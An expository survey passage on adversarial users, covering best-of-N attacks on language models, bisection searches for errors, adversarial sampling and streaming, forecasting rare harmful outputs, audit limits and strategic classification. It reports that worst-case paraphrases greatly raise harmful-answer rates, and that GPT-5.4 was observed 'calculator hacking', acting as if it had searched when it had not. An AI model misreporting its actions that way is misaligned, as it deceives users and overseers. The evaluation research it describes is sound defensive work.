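An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and with this many answers even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if every answer were harmless. The judge probably made mistakes less often than that, since it flagged answers to only 18% of the questions for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

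The simple retry calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success, but some questions are much more likely to get a harmful answer than others. Suppose the chance per attempt is 1 in 100 for half the questions and 1 in a million for the other half. The average is about 0.5%, and if every question had that chance, 1,000 attempts per question would get a harmful answer to more than 99% of them. The actual figure would be about 50%, because the attempts would succeed on nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second.

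*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of questions on which all N attempts fail falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller when more of the questions are very hard. If α is 0.5, cutting that share by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many attempts.

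### Users who search

Suppose a model gives each input a number between 0 and 1, and answers yes up to some cut-off and no above it. If its cut-off is one millionth too high, the model is wrong only on inputs between the correct cut-off and its own. A test of 10,000 random inputs would include none of these 99% of the time, and a tester would need about a million random inputs on average to find one.

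A user who sees the answers can find the strip by bisection. The user starts with 0, which gets a yes, and 1, which gets a no, then repeatedly queries the midpoint and substitutes it for the end that got the same answer. Each midpoint query halves the gap between the highest yes and the lowest no. After 20 of them the gap is 1/2^20, slightly less than a millionth, so the highest yes must lie inside the strip, where the correct answer is no.

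Making the model more accurate hardly slows this search. If the strip were a thousand times narrower, random testing would take a thousand times as long, but bisection would need only ten more queries. Bisection also works for inputs with many features, because the user can search along the line between an input that got a yes and one that got a no. It depends on the errors lying next to the boundary. If they were scattered at random, the model's answers wouldn't help the user find them, and bisection would be no faster than random testing.

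### The threshold game

Learning theorists study a similar search as a game between a learner and an adaptive adversary. In each round the adversary shows an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct one. The adversary's labels must all fit some cut-off b, so that inputs up to b are labelled yes and inputs above b are labelled no.

The adversary first shows 0.5. If the learner predicts yes, the adversary reveals a no, which puts b below 0.5, and shows 0.25 next. If the learner predicts no, the adversary reveals a yes and shows 0.75 next. Each label leaves half of the remaining cut-offs, so the adversary can repeat this forever. After 100 rounds the learner has made 100 mistakes. Some cut-off fits every label, so the regret is also 100. A learner that predicts by coin flip is still wrong half the time, because the adversary can choose labels by coin flip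 too.

This class of rules has VC dimension 1 and is very easy to learn from i.i.d. data. After 1,000 random examples, any cut-off that fits them is wrong on at most about 0.2% of new inputs on average.

The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the number of mistakes an adaptive adversary can force on any deterministic learner, even when some rule in the class is perfect. It is infinite for cut-offs on the real line but only 19 for cut-offs on a grid of a million points, because a learner who always predicts what most of the remaining cut-offs predict rules out at least half of them with each mistake.

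When no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can only try to keep its regret low, where regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule in the class. Alon and colleagues settled a question open since 2009 by proving that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds is of order √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension. For the grid of a million points and 10,000 rounds, √(dT) is about 436, so the guarantee is roughly four extra mistakes per hundred rounds, up to a constant factor.

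### Samples chosen by coin toss

The attack that fills a random sample with the smallest numbers in the stream is the threshold game with coin tosses in place of labels. The adversary uses each toss to choose which half of the range to use next. The attack also works on *reservoir sampling*, which maintains a sample of fixed size k. The sampler keeps the first k numbers, then accepts the i-th number with probability k/i and removes a random one from the sample to make room. With k = 1,000 and a stream of a million numbers, about 7,900 numbers enter the sample at some point, and the attack makes these the 7,900 smallest. The final sample therefore comes entirely from the lowest 0.8% of the stream.

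But halving a range a million times takes numbers with a million binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* that with ordinary precision a larger sample is enough. For a class of |R| rules, a reservoir sample of size

$$k \ge \frac{2\left(\ln|R| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

gives every rule's share of the stream to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, against any adaptive adversary. For cut-offs on 64-bit numbers, a margin of five points at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 numbers. If the stream were fixed in advance, about 740 would do.

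Alon and colleagues replaced the logarithm of the number of rules with the Littlestone dimension d, which gives a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². They also showed that if d is infinite, no sample size works for streams of every length. The Littlestone dimension is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, and it can be far smaller. For example, suppose there are infinitely many items and each rule picks out a single one. A learner who predicts "no" until the first mistake then knows the rule and makes no more mistakes, so d is 1. A modest sample is therefore enough to estimate every item's share of the stream, whatever the adversary does. For lines in the plane, the Littlestone and VC dimensions are of the same order, so an adaptive adversary raises the required sample size by at most a constant factor.

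### Streaming algorithms and their hidden randomness

A streaming algorithm processes more data than it can store by keeping a small summary. Many such algorithms make random choices at the start, and their guarantees hold only if the data don't depend on those choices. In 1999 Alon, Matias and Szegedy described an algorithm that estimates the sum of the squared counts of each kind of item in a stream. It gives each kind a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds up the signs of the items as they arrive. The square of this total is correct on average, because the products of different kinds' signs average to zero.

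*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes an attack by a user who can add and remove items and see the estimated sum of squares. If the algorithm keeps a single running total, the user adds one item of each kind in turn, keeping it if the estimate rises and removing it otherwise. With 10,000 kinds of item, about 5,000 items remain, all with the same sign. The true sum of squares is about 5,000, but the estimate is about 5,000², or 25 million. Practical versions average several totals, which weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

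Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* that the same dependence can arise by accident, without a hostile user, when one part of a large system supplies the data and another part acts on the answers.

An earlier defence runs many copies of the algorithm, each with its own random choices. It publishes one copy's answer and repeats it until the answer is out of date by, say, 10%. The new answer may reveal that copy's random choices, so the defence then discards the copy and moves to the next. If a count of distinct items can only grow, up to a million, it can grow by 10% at most about 145 times. But if items can also leave, the count may rise and fall any number of times, and each such change uses up a copy.

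Hassidim and colleagues reduced the number of copies to roughly the square root of the number of changes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their method uses differential privacy to protect the copies' random choices instead of the data. All the copies process the whole stream, and a noisy test checks whether about half of their answers differ too much from the published answer. If so, the method publishes a differentially private median of all the copies' current answers. The published answers barely depend on any one copy's random choices, so a stream that an adversary builds from those answers barely depends on them either. Most copies therefore remain about as accurate as they would be on a stream fixed in advance, and so does their median.

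Long streams with many deletions are still hard to handle. Woodruff and Zhou review proofs that no *linear sketch*, a summary made of weighted sums of the counts, can stay accurate on such streams when users adapt, unless its memory grows as a power of the number of kinds of item. Nearly all known algorithms for these streams are linear sketches. But they also present a robust algorithm for the sum of squares that needs much less memory, so deletions alone don't seem to be the obstacle.

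### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models can't run billions of test queries before a release, but they may be able to extrapolate from a few hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test query the probability p of a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer appeared. They convert p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores

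$$\log P(\psi > s) \approx as + b,$$

where P is the share of queries with a score above s. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it until the share is 1/n, which gives a forecast for the worst of n queries.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings for such queries, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities being forecast were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but they acknowledge that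 real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

Estimating p by repeated sampling takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal activations to steer it towards harmful answers, and sample from this altered model. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered one, so an answer that is a thousand times as likely from the altered model counts for a thousandth. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses a model's activations to sample, but it estimates the probability of one specified event, not the risk of a whole deployment.

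Using these more efficient estimates, Angell and colleagues measured how much the wording of a question matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each question, without trying to trick the target model. Qwen2.5-7B had a 1 in 5,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 45% chance with the worst paraphrase. A user who tried each paraphrase once would therefore get a harmful answer at least 45% of the time, whereas repeating the original question would take about 5,000 attempts on average. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk among unseen queries quite accurately, but they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the unseen queries were new wordings of questions they had already tested.

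OpenAI has tried to make its test queries resemble real use as closely as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. Automatic graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, and the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

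The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real software. In a comparison registered in advance, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

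Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

The simulation also can't show how users will respond to the new model, because the conversations record how they responded to the old one. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Safety defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. Angell and colleagues warn that even when attackers don't adapt, testing each prompt only a few times may give a false sense of security.

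### What an offline audit can establish

If the test record would look the same whether or not a system is safe in use, an auditor can't tell which is the case, and more test data or better statistics won't help. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes a new rule for who may access a system. The rule passes every check on stored requests. After deployment, it may stay safe, or a change in who uses a sensitive route may lead it to harm a small group.

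Suppose the auditor approves the rule with probability p, rejects it with probability q and abstains with probability r. These probabilities depend only on the record, so they are the same in both futures. Approval is wrong in the harmful future and rejection is wrong in the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two error rates is at least

$$\frac{1-r}{2}.$$

An auditor who abstains 20% of the time therefore has an error rate of at least 40% in one of the futures. Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments with identical records and opposite outcomes, and nine offline decision rules gave the same decisions for both members of every pair. The way they built the pairs guaranteed this result, and they don't estimate how often real audits face this problem.

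Data collected after deployment can distinguish the two futures. Behera and Payal's monitor tracks the harm rate in each group of users and approves the change only when every group's upper confidence bound is below a threshold. With 20,000 observations, it classified all 272 pairs correctly under their criterion. It decided reliably within 20,000 observations in only four of 18 harder settings, with smaller groups, narrower safety margins and missing data.

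Rare groups are hard to monitor because they supply little data. A group that makes up 2% of users provides 400 of the 20,000 observations. If there are two groups and the allowed error rate is 5%, the monitor's margin for that group is about 14 points, which is too wide to tell a 5% harm rate from a threshold of 15%. The monitor also assumes that each group's harm rate stays constant while it collects data. This would not hold for a group whose members were learning from the system's answers how to make it fail.

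## People who change their features to get a favourable decision

Most people who adapt to a model want a favourable decision, like the loan applicant who keeps an old bank account open, and aren't trying to make the model fail. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by how many books their parents own, because the number predicts success at school. Books are cheap, so parents who hear of this can buy many that nobody reads. The correlation was real before parents knew about the rule, and fresh data collected then would have confirmed it.

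Learning theorists study this as a game called *strategic classification*. First the institution publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each set of features. Each person then sees the rule and may change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Finally the institution applies the rule to the changed features. Brückner and Scheffer modelled spam filtering this way in 2011, but they defined the game on a training sample. Hardt and colleagues defined it on the whole population, so they also had to show how well a rule chosen on a sample would do on new people.

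In their version, acceptance is worth +1 to a person and rejection −1, so nobody pays more than 2 to get from one to the other. Someone whom the rule already accepts stays put. Anyone else looks for the cheapest features that the rule accepts, and changes to them if the cost is below 2. This is the person's *best response*, Δ(x). The *strategic loss* of a rule is its error rate after everyone has responded:

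$$L(f) = P\big(f(\Delta(x)) \neq h(x)\big),$$

where h(x) is the correct decision for a person whose original features were x. The change of features doesn't affect h. (A student who studies for an exam may really improve, and that needs a different model.)

### A cutoff that allows for gaming

Suppose university applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 are qualified. Each applicant can raise their score by up to 0.2 and will do so if that gets them in. If the university publishes a cutoff of 0.5, everyone who started above 0.3 gets in. The university therefore wrongly admits the 20% of applicants who started between 0.3 and 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, only applicants who started above 0.5 get in, and the error is zero.

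The higher cutoff works only because qualified applicants game it too. Those between 0.5 and 0.7, who make up 40% of the qualified, have to change their features to get a favourable decision that they would get without any change if nobody gamed. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, argue more generally that stricter cutoffs help the institution but leave the people it judges worse off.

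The error also depends on how many people respond:

| Applicants who respond | Error with cutoff 0.5 | Error with cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Half | 10% | 10% |
| All | 20% | 0% |

An ordinary test set, collected before anyone knew the rule, gives the errors in the first row. These errors put the two cutoffs in the wrong order if more than half of the applicants respond. If exactly half respond, every cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7 has an error of 10%, and the choice of cutoff only changes how the errors are split between unqualified applicants who get in and qualified applicants who don't.

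The university also has to know how much people can gain. If they can gain 0.3 instead of 0.2, a cutoff of 0.7 admits everyone above 0.4. If they can gain only 0.1, it rejects those between 0.5 and 0.6. The error is 10% in both cases.

### Costs that give every profile a price

With many features, the number of possible rules is enormous. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose among them when costs are *separable*, which means that

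$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\ c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives each set of features a cost that doesn't depend on how a person acquired it. Someone who goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books, and going back to 50 is free.

Whether someone can get in then depends only on the lowest-valued features that the rule accepts. If those have a value of s, everyone whose own features have a value above s − 2 will get in, however complicated the rule is. The institution therefore loses nothing by accepting all features with a value of at least s, and only has to choose s. The algorithm takes labelled examples, works out who would get in for each candidate s, and picks the s with the fewest errors. Because the institution knows the cost function, it can calculate how each person in the sample would respond, so it can learn from i.i.d. data in the ordinary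 way without watching anyone change their features.

Their theorem implies that about 400,000 examples are enough to get within ten points of the lowest possible strategic loss at 95% confidence. The constants are again very loose. If there are only 1,000 candidate values of s, the union bound gives the same guarantee with about 2,100 examples.

This works for any pattern of qualification, but the lowest possible loss may still be high. Suppose only applicants with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 were qualified. A rule that accepted only this band would admit everyone above 0.2, since applicants with higher scores could freely lower them. The university could do no better than reject everybody, which is the wrong decision for 20% of applicants.

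*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises separable costs because they require that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other is free in at least one direction. That is plausible for books, but a person who moves to another city and back pays for both moves. Hardt and colleagues extended their method to costs that are the minimum of k separable costs. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to k, but the running time grows like the number of examples to the power k, so 1,000 examples and three cost functions mean about a billion combinations to check. They also proved that finding a nearly optimal rule for arbitrary costs is NP-hard, even when the cost is an ordinary distance.

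They also tested what happens when the assumed costs are wrong, using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function was a rough guess at the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. The method still beat a standard classifier when this guess was well off and spammers gamed only a little. But according to *Oneshot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024), most work in the field assumes that the institution knows exactly how people would respond to any rule.

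### Manipulation graphs

Zhang and Conitzer proposed another way to describe which changes people can make, the *manipulation graph*. Each possible set of features is a point, and an arrow from x to x′ means that a person with features x can change them to x′. If scores come in hundredths, each score in the university example has arrows to the next 20. The largest number of arrows leaving any point is called k.

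A person gets in if the rule accepts their own point or any point they can reach, so every published rule acts as a different rule on the original features. If people can raise their score by 0.2, a published cutoff of 0.7 acts as a cutoff of 0.5. Cutoffs are as easy to learn as before, because each one only becomes another cutoff, but some other classes of rules get harder. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proved that when each person can reach at most k points, manipulation raises a VC dimension of d to at most about d log(kd), and in some cases to at least d log k. An institution that knows which points people can reach therefore needs at worst about log k times as many examples, apart from a smaller factor that depends on d. That is about four times as many when people have 20 options, and 20 times as many when they have a million.

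A small version of the construction has three applicants, each with eight options numbered 0 to 7, and eight rules with the same numbers. The binary digits of a rule's number determine which applicants it can accept. Rule 5 is 101 in binary, so it accepts option 5 for the first and third applicants and nothing else. Each rule accepts only options that share its number, so no two options can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1. But when applicants choose their options to get accepted, the eight rules produce all eight possible combinations of accepted applicants, so the VC dimension is 3.

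If people have infinitely many options, manipulation can make an easy class impossible to learn. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which applicants have scores of 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on, and each can move by up to ⅓. For every list of applicants, there is a rule that encodes the list in the decimals of the scores it accepts. The rule for "first and third" accepts only the scores 1.101 and 3.101. No score belongs to two rules, so the VC dimension is 1. After manipulation, however, every list has a rule that accepts exactly the applicants on it, so the VC dimension is as large as the number of applicants.

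Nobody would use a rule that accepts 1.101 and rejects 1.102. Filmus and colleagues show that the problem disappears if formulas can describe both the rules and the possible moves using a fixed number of parameters and only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear rules, decision trees and the usual kinds of neural networks. The condition "this person can reach a point that the rule accepts" then becomes a formula with the same parameters, and theorems from logic limit how many ways such formulas can label a set of points. The most general form of the result includes a constant of unknown size, but if the formulas use only polynomials, the result gives the number of examples explicitly.

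Cohen and colleagues also considered an institution that doesn't know the graph but has a finite list of candidates. During training, it looks at each person's original features and then publishes a rule that accepts any features except those. The person moves, which reveals one arrow. The institution then finds the candidate graphs that contain every observed arrow and, combined with some rule in the class, fit the labels. It picks the one with the fewest arrows, because a graph with arrows everywhere would be consistent with any move. The number of extra examples needed grows in proportion to k times the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the true graph isn't on the list, the guarantee is much weaker, and the error may be about k times that of the best available combination of graph and rule.

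### People who arrive one at a time

Some institutions must make decisions while they are still learning. Suppose an employer sees applicants one at a time, and only one of 100 certificates shows real skill. An applicant without a certificate can get any one of them, while an applicant who has one can leave it off the form but can't get another. The ideal rule accepts only applicants who show the good certificate. Holders of the other 99 are unqualified, but applicants with none count as qualified because they can get the good one.

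Rules that each pick out a single item have a Littlestone dimension of 1, so if nobody could change their features, the employer would need to make at most one mistake. With manipulation, an adversary can force 99 mistakes on any employer whose next rule is predictable. If the rule rejects everyone, the adversary sends an applicant with no certificate, whom the employer wrongly rejects without learning which certificate is good. If the rule accepts applicants with no certificate, the adversary sends someone with a worthless certificate, who leaves it off the form and is accepted. If the rule accepts only applicants with certificates, the adversary sends someone with a certificate it accepts, and the employer learns only that this one of the 100 certificates is worthless.

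Ahmadi, Blum and Yang proved in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) that no deterministic method can in general guarantee fewer than order k mistakes, even when the class has only about k rules. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, Cohen and colleagues found that the best deterministic guarantee is of order dk, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound falls to order d log k if the institution sees each person's original features before publishing the rule, as a college might if it already has an applicant's grades from two years earlier. The college can then choose a rule to suit that applicant, instead of one that must work for any applicant.

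### Hiding the rule

Institutions often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a rule can leak and that outsiders can often work out the rule from past decisions. If secrecy worked perfectly and no applicant changed their features, the university could use a cutoff of 0.5 with no errors and no burden on applicants.

Hiding a decision rule can cause more errors than publishing it, because applicants may act on a wrong guess about the rule. Suppose the university raises its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 without announcing it, and applicants assume last year's cutoff still applies. Those between 0.5 and 0.7 do not raise their scores, so the university rejects them all. The error is 20%, but there would have been no error if the university had published the 0.7 cutoff. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls the extra error from hiding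 a rule the *price of opacity*, and gives a condition under which it is positive.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who arrive in sequence and know every past rule but not the current one. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, for some γ between 0 and 1. Compared with publishing the current rule, hiding it can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or by the largest number of combinations of features from which applicants can reach any one combination.

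The first factor comes from applicants' memory. Suppose the institution has accepted option A for a long time and discovers that it should accept option B instead. Applicants who could choose either will keep choosing A for seven more rounds if γ = 0.9, and for 69 more if γ = 0.99. Each of these rounds can produce a mistake. If the institution published the change, applicants would switch at once.

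The second factor comes from what the institution can learn from a rejection. When applicants see the rule, those who can't satisfy it have no reason to change anything, so the institution knows that a rejected applicant's features are the original ones. Applicants who have to guess the rule may change their features and still be rejected, so a rejected applicant could have started from any point with an arrow to the one the institution sees.

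Shao and colleagues also give a method that makes at most on the order of d times both factors times k mistakes, ignoring logarithms. Another method accepts whatever any remaining rule in the class accepts, and its number of mistakes is at most on the order of the number of rules. These comparisons concern worst cases and deterministic institutions, so they don't show that secrecy usually backfires. They also depend on applicants always choosing the best option according to the average. Shao and colleagues observe that the mistakes may never stop if applicants sometimes choose another option.

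People may also copy applicants whom they have seen succeed. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, expect this wherever similar people can count on similar decisions. Each person's response then depends on other people's features, which a model where everyone responds separately to the rule can't represent. Suppose the university's cutoff is 0.7, but applicants know only of successful candidates with scores of 0.8 and try to match them. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 can't reach 0.8. If they give up, the university loses 10% of the population, all of them qualified, even though the cutoff would have produced no errors if applicants had responded to it directly.

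### Drawing the rule at random

The employer with 100 certificates can avoid most of its 99 mistakes if, for each applicant, it draws at random one of the certificates it hasn't ruled out, announces the draw, and accepts only that certificate. The adversary knows the odds but has to choose the applicant before the draw. An applicant with no certificate gets the announced one and is accepted. The holder of a worthless certificate is accepted only if the draw picks it, and either way the employer can then rule that certificate out. The chance of wrongly accepting such an applicant is 1 in 100 at first, then 1 in 99, and so on, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about four.

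This works only if the employer announces the draw before the applicant responds. If the draw is secret, an applicant with no certificate has to guess, and at first is accepted only 1% of the time. The adversary sends such an applicant whenever no option has more than a 50% chance of acceptance. Otherwise it sends an unqualified applicant who can use the likely option. Each round then has at least a 50% chance of a mistake until the employer has ruled out 99 certificates, so the employer makes about 50 mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that with secret draws the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which means the institution's average gap from the best fixed rule doesn't shrink to zero.

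Drawing the cutoff at random and keeping the result secret doesn't help the university either. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies institutions that publish only a probability of acceptance for each set of features. Suppose the university says it will use a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.7 with equal chance, and applicants will raise their scores by at most 0.1 for a half chance of acceptance. Those between 0.4 and 0.5 move up to 0.5 and are accepted half the time, while those between 0.5 and 0.6 don't move and are rejected half the time. The error is 10%, compared with zero for a fixed cutoff of 0.7.

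Even announced draws don't always help. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, proved the first lower bound for institutions that use them. With T arrivals, the expected number of mistakes can be at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{Td},\ dk\}.$$

In this construction, one of n options is again correct, but now the adversary keeps sending an unqualified person who can reach every option except that one. Whenever the institution draws a wrong option, it accepts this person and sees only the option they chose, so each mistake rules out just one possibility.

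The institution could learn more by accepting everyone for a round. Nobody would then need to change their features, so the person's original features would reveal the right option. But if the institution does this with a probability above about 1/√T, the adversary sends other unqualified people, whom the lenient rule wrongly accepts, causing about √T mistakes over the whole sequence. If the institution does it less often, it takes about √T rounds to learn the right option.

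Hutton and colleagues' method accepts everyone in a small share of rounds, chosen at random, and otherwise uses a rule drawn at random from those it hasn't yet ruled out. If few of the remaining rules would be wrong about the next person, the drawn rule is probably right, and if many would be wrong, accepting everyone rules them all out at once. With 1,000 rules, one of them perfect, and 10,000 people, their proof gives at most about 520 expected mistakes, about half of them from the rounds that accept everyone. Trying the rules one by one could lead to 999 mistakes.

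For infinite classes, their bound is of order √(Td log k). It improves on the deterministic guarantee only while T is below about dk², ignoring logarithms. For d = 1 and k = 1,000 options, that is about a million people.

When no rule in the class is perfect, the regret can still be as low as order √(T log |H|), where |H| is the number of rules. This is the same rate as when people can't change their features, and the best earlier bound grew like T^(3/4). Every rejected person has kept their original features, so the institution can work out how each rule in the class would have treated them. Earlier methods ignored this information, and the improvement comes from using it. The method also needs the option of accepting everyone, even if no rule in the class does so. An institution that restricts itself to the class can't match this rate until T is of order |H|² / log |H|.

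These results assume that people see which rule was drawn and change their features only when doing so gets them accepted. If the rule is hidden, a rejected person may have changed their features, and the institution can no longer work out how other rules would have performed. The institution must also know the manipulation graph. Hutton and colleagues cite a proof that without it, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of rules. A class of a million rules could then lead to on the order of a million mistakes, which is no better than trying the rules one at a time.

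## When gaming is improvement, and what field studies found

In the university example, raising a score never made an applicant more qualified. In other settings, changing a feature can also change the outcome that matters to the institution. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a savings account, and the records show that 90% of those applicants repay their loans, compared with 70% of the rest. Suppose also that half of the applicants have no credit-card debt, and 90% of them repay, compared with 70% of those in debt.

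If the lender starts to require an account, everyone may open one. This is *gaming*, because the overall repayment rate stays at 80%. Careful people tend both to open accounts and to repay loans, but opening an account doesn't make anyone careful. Paying off cards is *improvement* if card payments were the reason people defaulted. If the lender requires that instead, the rate rises to 90%.

These records don't tell the lender which feature to reward. The lender has to know how changing a feature would affect repayment, which is a causal question. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miller, Milli and Hardt showed in 2020 that encouraging improvement requires learning which features are causes. The two problems are equivalent. A lender who knows the causes of repayment can reward them. A reliable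 method for finding rules that make people improve would also reveal the causes, because rewarding anything else produces no improvement.

### Rules that use only causes

Góis and colleagues ask what an institution gains by ignoring every feature that doesn't cause the outcome being predicted. They call a feature *spurious* if it predicts the outcome only because some unrecorded factor affects both.

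Suppose applicants' debts are spread evenly between zero and six months' income. People who owe up to two months' income always repay a new loan, and people who owe more than four never do. Those in between repay only if their families can help in a bad month. Half of all applicants have such families. The lender doesn't record which ones do, but those applicants all have savings accounts that their parents opened for them, and nobody else has one.

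As long as nobody adapts, the lender makes no errors if it allows applicants with an account up to four months' debt and those without one up to two. If it ignores accounts and allows everyone up to two months' debt, it wrongly rejects applicants who have family help and owe between two and four months' debt. Dropping the spurious feature when nobody adapts therefore means wrongly rejecting a sixth of all applicants.

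Suppose that opening an account is free and that applicants will pay off up to two months' income to get a loan. Under the first rule, everyone opens an account and those who owe more than four months' income pay down to four. The lender accepts them all, and a third of them default. Under the rule that ignores accounts, everyone who owed four months' income or less pays down to two, gets a loan and repays it. The lender correctly rejects the rest, so it makes no errors.

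Góis and colleagues prove that some rule using only causal features always achieves this under three main conditions. The causes and the unrecorded factor must fully determine the outcome, moving a cause in the right direction must never make the outcome worse, and people must be willing to do enough to leave the range where the unrecorded factor matters. The rule then makes no errors, even if people become willing to do more. However, if applicants would pay off debt worth only one month's income, the lender would wrongly reject those with family help who owe between three and four months' income, about 8% of applicants.

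A second theorem covers the case where outcomes are partly random and the lender has only old data. It measures error by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to what happened. The penalty for the best model that uses only causes has a limit, however people adapt. Ignoring the spurious features adds at most the entropy of the unrecorded factor, which is one bit per applicant if half of them have family help. A model that uses spurious features has no such limit, because people can change those features until their relation to the outcome is quite different. This is a worst-case result, and such a model may well do better when few people adapt.

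The experiments behind this are simulations, some of which use real data for the observed feature. The theory also assumes that the institution knows which features cause the outcome, the problem Miller and colleagues identified. Even a causal feature can be gamed. For example, an applicant can pay off a credit card with an unrecorded loan from a cousin, which lowers their recorded debt but not the total they owe.

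### Who pays for a stricter rule

Milli and colleagues call the harm from stricter cutoffs *social burden*, the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. In the university example, applicants above 0.5 are qualified, and applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get in. Suppose a second group has the same scores, but raising them costs twice as much, so its members will raise theirs by at most 0.1. The table gives the burden as a share of what a place is worth.

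| Cutoff | Error, first group | Burden, first group | Error, second group | Burden, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

For the first group, each increase in the cutoff makes the university more accurate but adds to the burden. The gap between the groups also grows, from zero to 20% of the value of a place. At 0.7, the university makes no errors in the first group but rejects a fifth of the qualified applicants in the second, for whom the last step costs more than a place is worth. Cutoffs of 0.7 for the first group and 0.6 for the second would remove the errors, but the university would have to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group.

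But an easily gamed rule has victims too. Suppose only the first group applies and the university has places for half of them. With a cutoff of 0.5, 70% of applicants reach the cutoff, and the university has to draw lots. Two in seven qualified applicants then lose their places to chance. On average this costs qualified people 29% of a place's value, which is more than the 20% burden of the strict cutoff. (The strict cutoff puts the whole cost on those who started between 0.5 and 0.7, who may not find the average much comfort.)

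People who get in by gaming can also be worse off for it, for example if they default and lose their homes. Góis and colleagues therefore count a loss for every wrong acceptance. In the debt example, if a loan is worth two months' income to an applicant, switching to the rule that ignores accounts makes applicants better off on average when a default costs the borrower more than two months' income. Góis and colleagues give another example in which applicants gain even though a default costs them somewhat less than the loan is worth. They note that Milli and colleagues' result assumes features have no effect on outcomes, so nobody can improve.

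### Paying phone users to look like high earners

Experiments can measure how much people game a rule and how much a robust rule helps. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report what they believe to be the first such field test. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded the owners' phone use. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to set credit limits. Lenders had reason to worry about gaming, since one swindler had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and taken $30,000 in a day.

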